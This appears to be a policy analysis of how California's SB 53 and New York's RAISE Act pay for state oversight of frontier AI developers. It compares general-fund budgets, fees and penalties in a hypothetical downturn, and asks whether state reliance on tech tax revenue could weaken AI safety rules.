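California and New York have passed the two main state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

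California pays for this work from the general fund. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis of the bill's costs, put the Department of Justice's share at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. The department told the committee that it could not cover the cost from its existing budget.

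That estimate dates from August 2025, when the bill still required companies to send incident reports to the Department of Justice. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers then moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and left enforcement with the attorney general, who runs the Department of Justice. The cost now falls on two agencies, and the department may need fewer than eight people.

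AI oversight is a tiny part of the work of both the Department of Justice and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's January budget gave the Department of Justice $508 million from the general fund and 6,093 positions (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services was to have 1,914 positions and $3 billion, including $483.9 million from the general fund (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The Department of Justice's general fund money was due to fall by 3.6 percent in a year of booming revenue, but technical and workload adjustments caused the fall, so it isn't evidence of a deliberate cut to enforcement.

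SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give university researchers and start-ups access to the hardware needed for AI research. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, so lawmakers could stop it when budgets are tight without repealing the law. The state's Government Operations Agency expected the planning alone to cost $2.5 million.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to pay proportional shares of its direct and indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*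 notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's had such a charge.

The act sets no budget or staff number for the new office. The governor's 2025-26 budget proposed 1,441 staff and $471 million for the whole department that houses it, according to PEF (2025), a union of New York State employees. The department already charges banks and insurers for much of the cost of supervising them.

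Penalties are a third possible source of money, but a poor one for paying salaries. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before late amendments, according to the California Legislature. Two maximum fines a year would match the estimated cost of the Department of Justice's staff, but there would be no fines if every company complied. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act does not reserve that money for the new office.

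Penalties can still help an established agency. California's Department of Justice asked for $1.1 million and three positions to pursue illegal gambling apps, according to Citizen Portal. The funding would come from its Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from consumer cases, so the department could make the request only because it had won earlier cases.

### How the money behaves in a downturn

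Suppose two states each have an eight-person AI office that costs $2 million in the first year and 3 percent more each year after. One state pays from its general fund and, after a crash, cuts every unprotected agency to 10 percent below its original budget in year 2 and 20 percent below in year 3. Those cuts are about the size of California's projected gaps with and without a crash. The other state divides the cost equally among five developers, one of which closes before year 3.

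| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of eight staff | $2.00m | $2.06m | $2.12m |
| **General fund:** budget | $2.00m | $1.80m | $1.60m |
| Staff the office can pay | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **Fees:** budget | $2.00m | $2.06m | $2.12m |
| Staff the office can pay | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Charge per developer | $400,000 | $412,000 | $530,000 |

The office that relies on the general fund loses a quarter of its staff in two years. In a team of eight, that could mean losing the only people who can understand a technical incident report. The state saves almost nothing. California's estimated $2 million is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its general fund, but across-the-board cuts include small offices even when the savings are this small.

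The cut would also come at a bad time, because a crash in AI shares would lower tax revenue and put AI companies under pressure to save money, perhaps by spending less on safety.

The fee-paid office keeps all its staff, and the four remaining developers pay 29 percent more each. The $530,000 charge is about 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to pay it. The weak point is the small number of payers. If only one or two large developers were left, each could reasonably complain about the bill, and the office would depend on companies it might have to take to court.

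Fees protect an agency's budget only if they keep pace with its costs. California's firearms bureau relies partly on a fee that buyers pay for each gun, now $37.19 in total, so its income rises and falls with sales. According to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026), spending from the bureau's main fee account has exceeded revenue since 2022-23, and the governor's budget estimated that the account would run out of money in 2026-27 without new action. Fees and other special funds paid for the whole bureau until 2019-20, when lawmakers began adding general fund money. The general fund now provides 51 percent of the bureau's $70.4 million budget, partly because lawmakers used it to pay for new gun laws. An AI office that charged a fixed fee per model could face a similar shortfall as its duties grew.

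New York's method avoids this problem because the state works out the cost and then divides it among the companies. But the office could still shrink. The legislature has to approve the Department of Financial Services' spending even when companies pay for it, and a governor can freeze hiring across the state government. The department expected to lose 194 people to ordinary departures in 2025-26, about 14 percent of its staff. A one-year freeze would leave that many posts empty, even though the companies would have paid the salaries.

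Charging only for actual costs has another advantage in a slump, when states often borrow from special accounts that have built up a balance, as California has done. An office that collects only what it spends has little for them to borrow.

Lawmakers could also have moved some of the oversight work to the companies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, so the yearly checks would have continued even if the state's own staff shrank. The final law has no such requirement.

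### A state that needs the companies it regulates

Fees protect an AI office's budget, but the state still has a larger financial interest in the industry. California collects about $14 billion a year in withholding on stock pay at ten large technology companies, or $1.4 billion from each on average. If an average one of them moved a tenth of its Californian staff to Texas, the state would lose about $140 million a year, 70 times the estimated yearly cost of the Department of Justice's AI staff. Not all ten companies develop frontier models, but a governor would have to take a threat to move staff seriously from any of them.

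Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at the industry group Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, told CalMatters that "California's social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry". CalMatters reported her comment as part of an argument that the state should help the AI sector succeed, partly by not overregulating it. The group also opposed SB 53, warning that vague rules could push AI development out of the state or abroad.

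Harger is right that California depends on revenue from the AI boom, which the June 2026 budget used to put off cuts to health care. But the conclusion that California should regulate lightly follows only if the rules would noticeably reduce the companies' value or drive their staff away. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The bill's supporters argued that its demands were small compared with what these companies already did voluntarily. Such duties seem unlikely to move share prices as much as interest rates or doubts about AI profits do. Harger's argument would be stronger against a rule that delayed the release of models or limited their training.

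Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, replied to critics that "safety does not stifle success". A company would not necessarily escape the rules by moving away. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates in the state, even if the developer has no office there, much as a company tax based on sales follows the customers. A company could still move its staff to put pressure on lawmakers, but it would usually lose experienced employees and gain little legal relief.

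The state also has financial reasons to regulate AI. A catastrophic AI accident would cost it money for emergency services and health care, and could lower the share prices that support the budget. A government short of cash is likely to give too little weight to preventing such an accident, because the benefit is uncertain and lies in the future, whereas income tax arrives every month.

### Has revenue influenced a decision on regulation?

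There is no direct evidence that it has. Governors and legislatures in the two states have weakened or blocked AI safety bills several times, and none of the reasons they gave concerned tax revenue.

- In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required safety testing and created a state board to regulate frontier models. Newsom objected that it applied strict standards to large models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it did not rest on enough evidence about how AI was developing.
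- In 2025 California's lawmakers made SB 53 lighter before passing it. Besides cutting the maximum fine, they let companies keep risk assessments of models used only internally out of public view.
- When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to change it. Her memorandum on signing complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

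These official reasons are weak evidence, because a governor worried about revenue probably wouldn't admit it in a veto message. But the legislature's cost analysis of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. The Appropriations Committee counted the cost of staff, consultants and even court time, which it put at about $1,000 an hour, but included no estimate of lost tax revenue.

The two states give mixed evidence on whether depending on AI companies for revenue leads to lighter rules. New York's budget depends more on banks than on AI developers, so it has less to lose, and its law is somewhat stricter. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they face higher fines for repeat violations and the charge for the new office. But California, which depends most on AI companies, passed its law first, and New York used much of it as a model. Two states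 are far too few to separate the effect of revenue from differences in governors, lobbying and timing.

A state would find it harder to resist pressure for lighter AI rules after a crash, when it could have a $30 billion deficit and a company could offer to keep its staff there in return. If the official analysis of an AI safety bill included an estimate of lost tax on stock pay, that would be an early public sign that revenue had become a factor in the decision.
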